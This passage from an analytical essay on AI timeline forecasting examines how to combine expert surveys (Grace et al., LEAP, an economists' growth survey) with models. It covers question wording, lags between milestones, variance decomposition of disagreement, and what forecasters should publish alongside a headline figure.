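The gamma curves that Grace and colleagues used can match two of a person's three answers exactly, but not always all three. Some individual fits were very poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with flexible ones that pass through all three answers, and the combined forecast hardly changed.

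Taking the median of the curves instead of the mean had a larger effect, especially early and late in the forecast. For example, five experts might put the chance that all occupations will be automated by 2090 at 0%, 5%, 10%, 90% and 100%. The mean is 41% and the median is 10%. If the middle expert moves from 10% to 90%, the mean rises to 57% and the median to 90%. Actual respondents are similarly split on occupations, with one cluster near 0% for the late twenty-first century and another near 100%.

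Adamczewski also treated tasks and occupations as two wordings of one question and combined the answers with equal weight.

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's figure of 2110 for occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116. The move to 2073 comes mainly from merging the questions, since the new methods give similar median years to the old ones when applied to each question separately. The gap between tasks and occupations also appears in the raw answers. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answer for a 50% chance of automation was 20 years away for all tasks and 70 years away for all occupations.

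Adamczewski merged the questions because readers tend to remember only one date, usually the earlier one. Of seven articles citing the survey's dates, six gave only the date for tasks. The merged date, 2073, makes sense if both questions describe the same event and their wording adds errors in opposite directions. If respondents had two different events in mind, 2073 doesn't forecast either of them. A forecaster who wants to correct a model would do better to fit each date separately and show both results.

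### The dispute over LEAP's scenarios

LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress through 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and produce a three-minute song as good as one from a major label. Household robots could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. The scenarios covered what AI could do cheaply and reliably, whether or not people used it.

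Yarrow Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the slow scenario assumed a great deal of progress, that panelists had no slower option, and that the label "slow" might have anchored their answers. Connacher Murphy, one of LEAP's authors, replied that panelists were choosing the scenario that best matched their expectations, so someone who expected stagnation could still choose the slow one. Murphy added that more scenarios would have made the survey more tiring, and that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

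Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a grant to the institute, argued that the experts' answers showed no sign of serious bias because they gave the slow scenario only 28%. Bouchard replied that a high figure could equally have been taken as evidence that respondents had seen past the wording. Only a second version of the question could measure the wording's effect, as it did for tasks and occupations. This is a good argument for testing the wording, but it does not show which way the answers were biased. The slow scenario's software requirements also look less demanding now that Todd has found that most forecasts of the following months were too cautious. Robots are a better example for Bouchard, who noted that Metaculus forecasters did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032.

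A separate problem affected how the institute reported the answers. It wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, but panelists had forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose that scenario in 2030. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how different the two can be. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel will choose "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

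0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%.

A forecast of the share of panelists who will choose "rapid" is different again. If a forecaster gives a rapid future a 23% chance, and expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" in that future and 20% in any other, the best answer under a squared-error score, which LEAP used, is the probability-weighted average share, again 36%. Under an absolute-error score, it is 20%. The same belief can therefore produce answers of 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on the question and the scoring rule.

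The institute corrected its wording in response. Its researchers defended asking about the panel's future votes, saying they can score such a forecast, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was. They also said the error had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it concerned one of 18 questions. titotal proposes asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding a question that can be scored.

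Anyone using the 23% to reweight a model should treat it as an average vote share. They would need to estimate what share of panelists would call each simulated future rapid, then choose weights that bring the average to 23%. With shares of 90% and 20%, as above, that average implies only a 4% chance of rapid progress. If everyone would vote for the correct scenario, the implied chance is 23%. Some panelists may not have been forecasting vote shares. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, admitted to misreading the question as one about probability.

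### Building a bridge between milestones

Forecasts of two different events become comparable if someone states how long the later event will take to follow the earlier one. Let *A* be the year in which the automated coder arrives and *L* the lag until AGI. The probability of AGI by year *t* is

Σₐ P(*A* = *a*) × P(*L* ≤ *t* − *a* | *A* = *a*).

For each year the automated coder might arrive, this calculates the chance that the lag is short enough for AGI to arrive by *t*, then averages those chances across the years.

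Suppose a model forecasts that the automated coder will arrive in 2028, 2030 or 2035, and a forecaster expects AGI to follow after a lag of 2, 5 or 10 years. The lag has the same probabilities whenever the coder arrives. Each cell gives the year of AGI and its probability. All the numbers are invented.

| Automated coder | 2-year lag (25%) | 5-year lag (50%) | 10-year lag (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
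| 2028 (30%) | 2030: 7.5% | 2033: 15% | 2038: 7.5% |
| 2030 (40%) | 2032: 10% | 2035: 20% | 2040: 10% |
| 2035 (30%) | 2037: 7.5% | 2040: 15% | 2045: 7.5% |

Adding up the cells gives a 52.5% chance of AGI by 2035, so the model and the lag together imply a median of 2035. If a panel's median for AGI is 2037, the medians are only two years apart. Comparing the panel's median with the model's 2030 median for the automated coder would make the gap look like seven years. Comparing probabilities for the two events by 2030 can be even more misleading. The model gives the automated coder a 70% chance by then, while the panel might give AGI 10%, but the model's equivalent figure for AGI is 7.5%, slightly below the panel's.

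An uncertain lag also widens the forecast, from a standard deviation of 2.8 years for the automated coder to 4.0 years for AGI. The AGI figure would be larger if a late coder tended to be followed by a long lag, as might happen if a shortage of computing power delayed both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the coder's arrival date and the lag, it would be 4.9 years.

Halstead's August 2026 forecast explicitly links the arrival of the automated coder to that of top-expert-dominating AI through a lag. The model supplied a lag for each simulated future, but it left out the possibility that AI would speed up the design and production of hardware. Halstead therefore gave each future a maximum lag, chosen with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. An eight-year lag, for example, would stay the same half the time and otherwise fall to five or two years. To allow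 for unknown delays, Halstead also gave each future a 25% chance of a minimum lag of six months.

Experts can also estimate the lag between one event and another. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked how likely AI was to become vastly better than people at all professions after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30, so a forecaster extending the survey's dates to superintelligence should allow for a delay.

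Even when nobody has stated the lag between two events, their order gives a bound. Machines that can do every task can write software, so a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042 implies at least a 50% chance of an automated coder by then. A model with a median date of 2030 for the coder satisfies this bound and needs no reweighting.

A lag of a few years between the automated coder and AGI cannot explain the gap between every pair of forecasts. LEAP's median for AGI, 2050, is twenty years after Lifland's August median for the automated coder. Halstead thought that allowing for automated hardware research would make a lag of more than five years quite unlikely. LEAP's definition also requires AGI to be on sale at a limited price, which might add a little more time, but would leave most of the twenty years unexplained. Panelists could agree with Lifland about the coder but expect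 a much longer lag, or they could expect the coder itself to arrive later than he does. Their AGI date alone is consistent with either view.

### Disagreement that shared definitions leave in place

RAND's researchers conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about AI timelines. People with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. The review does not measure how much each cause contributes. Differing definitions cannot explain why Kokotajlo and Lifland disagree widely about when the automated coder will arrive, because they share a definition, a condition and a set of equations.

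The review traces the remaining disagreement to three questions. The first is whether current methods will reach AGI with more computing power and data, or AGI needs a new approach. The second is how fast AI will improve once it can do much of the research itself. Some people expect a feedback loop to compress years of progress into months, while others expect bottlenecks to delay superintelligence by a decade or more after AI research is automated. The third is how quickly businesses and governments will put advanced AI to use.

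The milestone determines which of these disputes affects a forecast. The date of an automated coder depends mainly on how far current methods can go, and the lag from there to superintelligence depends on the feedback loop. Adoption matters for a milestone such as 15% economic growth, but hardly at all for one that requires only a working system inside a laboratory. If a model and a panel agree about the automated coder but are decades apart on 15% growth, a forecaster cannot use better coding benchmarks to decide which to trust.

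RAND's researchers suggest watching whether larger models can handle genuinely new problems, and tracking the share of AI research done by AI. They expect the dispute about adoption to be harder to settle gradually. The review found rapid uptake of AI but little effect on national economic statistics. One would see this pattern if AI were spreading slowly, but also in the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy.

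## Whether combining hides or reveals disagreement

People who share a definition can still disagree widely, and a combined forecast may not show it. Suppose every member of one panel gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030. On a second panel, half the members say 90% and half say 10%. Both panels average 50% under either a linear or a logarithmic pool. A model that already gives 50% matches both averages, so reweighting it to fit either one changes nothing.

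Yet every member of the second panel disagrees with the model. Moving it from 50% to either 90% or 10% takes a relative entropy of

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37,

almost twice the 0.193 for moving it from 50% to 20%. The average matches the model only because the two camps err from it in opposite directions.

The difference between the panels matters to anyone who can learn more before acting. Suppose that preparing for advanced AI costs 30, and that its arrival by 2030 would cause a loss of 100 without preparation and no loss with it. If the chance of arrival by then is 50%, a planner should prepare, because 30 is less than the expected loss of 50. Suppose also that a study could show which camp on the divided panel is right, and that the planner considers the two camps equally likely to be right. The planner would prepare at a cost of 30 if the study favored the early camp,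 and do nothing and face an expected loss of 10 if it favored the late camp. The average cost would fall from 30 to 20, so the study is worth up to 10. The same study would be worth nothing with the unanimous panel, because there are no camps to choose between.

Averaging does less harm when the differences between experts are only noise, but experts on AI often give reasons for theirs. Murphy and colleagues quote one LEAP panelist who saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI" and another who called the rapid-progress scenario "unhinged". They also asked experts for the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The median answer was 60%, but a tenth of the experts said 95% or more and another tenth said 10% or less.

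Dates can hide a split among panelists even when they are published with a range. The Forecasting Research Institute gave LEAP's dates for AGI as 2039, 2050 and 2065. It usually takes the median answer for each quantile separately, so the range from 2039 to 2065 describes how unsure a typical panelist is. The published figures would be the same whether everyone on the panel had given those three dates, or a third had answered 2030, 2032 and 2035, another third 2039, 2050 and 2065, and the rest 2070, 2080 and 2095.

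### Separating disagreement from uncertainty

A forecaster can measure how much of a combined forecast's spread comes from disagreement. If *Y* is the outcome and *I* is an expert picked at random, the law of total variance gives

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *I*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *I*]).

The first term is the experts' own uncertainty, averaged over the panel. The second is the variance of their expected outcomes, which measures disagreement. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the first term is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is each expert's probability for the event, and the second is the variance of those probabilities.

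| | Everyone says 50% | Half say 70%, half 30% | Half say 90%, half 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Experts' own uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Disagreement | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| Disagreement as a share of the total | 0% | 16% | 64% |
| Each expert's relative entropy from a model that gives 50% | 0 | 0.08 | 0.37 |

The middle column shows that disagreement can be serious even when its share of the variance is small. When a panel is split between 70% and 30%, disagreement makes up only 16% of its variance. This is because variance squares every difference, and the outcome of a single uncertain event varies a great deal even when everyone agrees on its probability.

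Murphy and colleagues used this method on LEAP's first three surveys. They fitted a curve to each person's 25%, 50% and 75% quantiles, pooled the curves and split the variance. Across all questions that asked for quantiles, disagreement accounted for 51% of the variance and the experts' own uncertainty for 49%. The table gives the share due to disagreement on three of those questions.

| Question | Earliest date | Latest date |
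|---|---|---|
| Share of new US drug sales that come from AI-discovered drugs | 59% (2027) | 52% (2040) |
| Share of US ride-hailing trips in driverless vehicles | 47% (2027) | 47% (2030) |
| Share of US work hours in which people use generative AI | 35% (2025) | 47% (2030) |

A quarter of the experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of new drug sales in 2040, while another quarter expected 10% or less. The median forecast was 25%, in the wide gap between these two groups.

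These shares are approximate because variance depends heavily on the extremes, and half of each person's probability lies outside their two outer quantiles, where the fitted curve is an extrapolation. Some apparent disagreement may also come from people interpreting the same question differently, which splitting the variance cannot separate from real disagreement. Murphy and colleagues dropped a question about AI in school classrooms because forecasters had read it in opposite ways, and titotal found a similar ambiguity in LEAP's scenario question.

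### What economists disagree about

A further split can show what people disagree about. Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the survey of economists and others described earlier, and concluded the opposite.

Each economist gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for average US growth over the five years to 2030. They did this twice, once with everything considered and once on the assumption that AI progresses rapidly. They also gave the probability of rapid progress. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to each set of quantiles, then worked out what the economist must expect if progress is slow or moderate. For example, an economist who expects 2.5% growth overall, and 3.3% in a rapid scenario with a 10%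 chance, must expect

(2.5 − 0.1 × 3.3) / 0.9 = 2.4%

in the other scenarios. The variance follows from a similar subtraction. For 11–21% of economists, depending on the question, this gave an impossible negative variance, and the researchers left those answers out.

They then pooled the distributions. In effect, they picked a scenario at random according to the economists' average probabilities, then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's distribution for the scenario. Economists who thought a scenario more likely had a greater chance of being picked for it. Applying the law of total variance first to scenarios and then to economists splits the pooled variance into four parts.

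| Source of variance in growth to 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% |

The standard deviation of the pooled forecast is about 1.5 percentage points of growth. The 16.1% therefore means that, for a given scenario, economists' expected growth rates typically differ from the average by about 0.6 points. An economist's own uncertainty within a scenario is about 1.3 points, since even someone sure of how AI will develop has to allow for recessions and other influences on growth.

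The last two rows together make up 5.1% of the variance (they add up to slightly more because of rounding). It would be a mistake to read this as the amount of disagreement about AI progress, which is only 0.3%. The 5.1% measures how much average growth differs between scenarios, and it equals

*P*(1 − *P*) × *d*²

divided by the total variance, where *P* is the average probability of rapid progress and *d* is the extra growth it brings. The economists' *P* was 14%, and the published figures imply that *d* is about one percentage point. Disagreement about AI progress is the variance of the economists' individual probabilities, multiplied by the same *d*². It would reach the full 5.1% only if each economist were certain either that progress would be rapid or that it would not.

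So the result partly reflects the economists' belief that even rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth by 2030. If they had expected it to add five points, all else equal, the share between scenarios would have been almost 60%. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress would still have accounted for only 3 or 4%, because the middle half of economists put that chance between about 7% and 20%. Karger and colleagues' conclusion is fairly robust in this respect, although a panel with more people who expect rapid progress would give a different answer.

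The choice of scenarios also affects the split. The economists disagreed much more about slow progress, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17% and 60%. Because the calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one scenario, it counts any effect of that dispute on growth as disagreement within a scenario. The effect is probably small. Median growth forecasts were 2.0% for slow progress and 2.6% for moderate, and if we treat these as averages, separating the two scenarios would move at most about 3% of the total variance out of the within-scenario share.

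It is harder to tell how much the content of the scenarios mattered. Each one combined coding, research, creative work and robotics, so two economists could both accept "rapid progress" while one might picture AI that only just qualifies and the other AI far beyond that. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that some of the 16.1% could therefore actually be disagreement about AI. They doubt that much of it is, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

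Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% a year in the pooled distributions, so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate the variance. Some AI experts expected growth well above that. The cap is reasonable for describing most economists' views, but it understates the disagreement over explosive growth, which matters most to people who expect it. Among the fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts, some thought that US GDP might stop being a relevant measure, or that the United States might no longer exist, possibilities that an average growth rate cannot convey.

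The split also changes with the outcome. For the share of adults in work or looking for it, disagreement within scenarios rises from 11.6% of the variance in 2030 to 39.7% in 2050. Forecasts of five-year growth are a poor guide to how much experts disagree about AI timelines, because everyone anchors on a century of growth figures and ordinary fluctuations add a lot of uncertainty. LEAP's questions about new uses of AI are more like questions about arrival dates, and disagreement makes up about half the variance on those questions.

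### Why agreement is weak evidence

Disagreement is not a reliable measure of uncertainty, so a combined forecast is not necessarily safe when the experts agree. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) describes one reason. When everyone's information is old, their forecasts all drift towards the same long-run average, so disagreement falls while each person's uncertainty rises.

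Suppose a quantity is subject to random shocks but tends to move a fifth of the way back to its long-run average each month. One forecaster's data are two months older than another's. When the fresher data are a month old, the variance of the difference between the two forecasts is 38% of the quantity's long-run variance, and the variance of the better-informed forecaster's error is 36%. When the fresher data are five months old, the variance of the difference falls to 6% and the error variance rises to 89%. The forecasts are closer together even though both forecasters know less about the quantity's current value. Something similar could happen to a panel on AI timelines if its members all rely on last year's published benchmark scores.

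Disagreement tends to be higher on questions that are hard to forecast. In *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026), a council of AI advisers forecast price movements. Its average error was 10.3 percentage points on the quarter of questions where the advisers disagreed least and 21.1 points on the quarter where they disagreed most. A rule that always predicted no change had similar errors, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The advisers disagreed most about the prices that later moved furthest. The questions they agreed on were easier, and on those they did no better than the rule.

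A panel's accuracy also does not show how much its members disagree. *Prompting for Policy* (2025) compared human economic forecasters with language models prompted to play different personas. The two groups' errors were identical in seven of 16 comparisons and often close in the others. Yet the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the personas' forecasts was mostly below 0.001 percentage points, while the smallest typical gap among the humans was 0.17. A reader who saw only each panel's headline forecast and track record could not have known that the humans disagreed far more than the personas did.

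### Fitting the model to one expert at a time

Combining models with experts can also expose disagreement, if the forecaster fits the model to each expert before averaging. Suppose that in the 1,000-draw model that gives advanced AI a 50% chance by 2030, algorithms improve fast in half the draws and slowly in the other half. Advanced AI arrives by 2030 in 80% of the fast draws but only 20% of the slow ones.

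| | Model | Fitted to 90% | Fitted to 10% | Average of the two fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in weight of draws that reach AI by 2030 | – | × 1.8 | × 0.2 | none |
| Change in weight of the other draws | – | × 0.2 | × 1.8 | none |
| Effective size of 1,000 draws | 1,000 | 610 | 610 | 1,000 |
| Probability of fast algorithmic progress | 50% | 74% | 26% | 50% |

A forecaster who averaged the experts first would see only the final column. The separate fits show that both camps disagree with the model, and by how much. They also express the camps' dispute about the date as a dispute about the speed of algorithmic progress. If the model is otherwise right, the early camp must think fast progress is much more likely than the late camp does.

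The forecaster can then ask the experts whether they believe this. Suppose a member of the early camp replies that fast algorithmic progress is only 50% likely. Fitting the model to both of that expert's answers raises the relative entropy from 0.37 to 0.52. The probability of advanced AI by 2030 if algorithms improve slowly rises from 20% in the original model to 81%. So this expert disagrees with the model's assumption that slow algorithmic progress would delay AI. Perhaps they think that more computing power would be enough. The two camps could exchange evidence on that question, which they can't do by comparing only their overall forecasts of 90% and 10%.

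Sometimes no weights will fit an expert's answers, which is also informative. Suppose again that superintelligence never precedes advanced AI in the model. One expert gives advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2035 and superintelligence a 40% chance, and a second gives 60% and 30%. Their averages are 45% and 35%, which the model can match. Fitting the experts separately shows that the first expert's answers are impossible under the model. That expert may have made a mistake, or may expect an AI that is superhuman at research but fails the test for "advanced AI" in some other respect. In the second case, the model is missing a possible future that it should include, and fitting only the average would have hidden this.

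These fits suggest what an expert might believe but don't prove it. Entropic tilting changes the model as little as possible, and the expert may have a quite different picture. The model can also represent a dispute only through its inputs, so a doubt about regulation may look like one about algorithms. With a few hundred panelists, some individual answers will be careless, so it may be better to fit the model to groups of people with similar forecasts.

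No one appears to have published an AI timeline model fitted to each member of a panel. Halstead's reweighting of the AI Futures Model came closest, but it used one person's judgement. Where experts give probabilities for the same date ranges, fitting the model to each expert leaves the headline forecast unchanged.

### Leaving the forecasts uncombined

Some people would present the forecasts separately rather than average them. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reviews five groups of experts one by one and finds that every group has moved its dates earlier in recent years. It concludes that none of the forecasts is especially reliable, and that AGI before 2030 is within the range of expert opinion, although many experts disagree.

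A range like this is enough when the same decision is best across all of it. The planner described earlier loses 100 if advanced AI arrives by 2030 without preparation. If preparing costs 5, it is worthwhile at any probability above 5%, so both the 90% camp and the 10% camp would recommend it. If it costs 95, neither would. In both cases the planner can decide without resolving the disagreement. A combined figure of 50% would not help with the decision, and it would wrongly suggest that someone believes the probability is 50%.

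At a cost of 30, however, the camps give opposite advice and the planner still has to choose. If the early camp gets weight *w*, preparing is worthwhile when

0.9*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*) > 0.3,

or when *w* is above 25%. A planner who wants the lowest expected cost and decides not to prepare is therefore treating the early camp as less than 25% likely to be right, whether or not they say so. This is a good reply to the view that forecasters should never combine forecasts. But it also shows the value of having them separately. The planner doesn't need to settle on an exact weight, only to judge whether it is above 25%, and people who disagree about the weight may still agree on that.

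A planner could avoid weights by choosing the action whose largest possible regret is smaller, where regret means the extra cost compared with the best choice. If the early camp is right, failing to prepare has an expected cost of 90 instead of 30, a regret of 60. If the late camp is right, preparing costs 30 instead of 10, a regret of 20. This rule favours preparing, but the most extreme forecasts determine its answer. If preparation cost 50, the two regrets would be equal at 40, and a single new panelist who said 95% would make the rule favour preparing, even if a thousand others said 10%.

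Publishing a range has the same weakness. A range from 10% to 90% could describe an evenly divided panel or one with a single dissenter at each end. Whoever draws up the range also has to decide whose forecasts to include. Rennert and colleagues, for example, left out the expert who allowed for the possibility that civilisation would end. Separate distributions, with the number of people behind each, are much more useful.

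### What to publish beside the headline

LEAP's reports already include much of what a combined forecast should. For example, Murphy and colleagues give a median of 18% for the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030, along with several measures of spread.

| Measure | Result | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3–34.6% | Uncertainty and disagreement together |
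| Middle half of the experts' medians | 9–30% | Disagreement |
| Medians of the experts' 25% and 75% quantiles | 9–28% | A typical expert's own uncertainty |
| Split of the variance | 47% disagreement, 53% uncertainty | How the two compare |

In the survey of economists, the median 10% and 90% quantiles for growth to 2030 were 1.0% and 4.0%. The pooled distribution, which includes disagreement between economists, runs from 0.7% to 4.6%. Karger and colleagues use the narrower range for their main results, because pooling even well-calibrated forecasts can produce a badly calibrated one, and the wider range to study disagreement. The more accurate range may therefore hide more of the disagreement, which is a good reason to report both.

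A forecast that also uses a model should report the model's probability before any adjustment, the experts' probability, and the relative entropy between the model and each expert or group of experts. The relative entropy between the model and the experts' average is not enough, since it was zero for the panel split between 90% and 10%. The forecaster should also state the weights and the pooling rule, list any forecasts they left out and explain why, and confirm that all the forecasts were for the same milestone under the same conditions.

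The best option is to publish every individual's forecast, anonymously if necessary. Anyone can then recalculate the combination with different weights, fit a model to the forecasts of the panel members they find most convincing, or check the forecasts against events. For instance, if one expert gave a 95% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 and another gave 10%, a solution by then would multiply the odds favoring the first expert over the second by 9.5. Someone who had kept only the panel's median of 60% could not make that adjustment.
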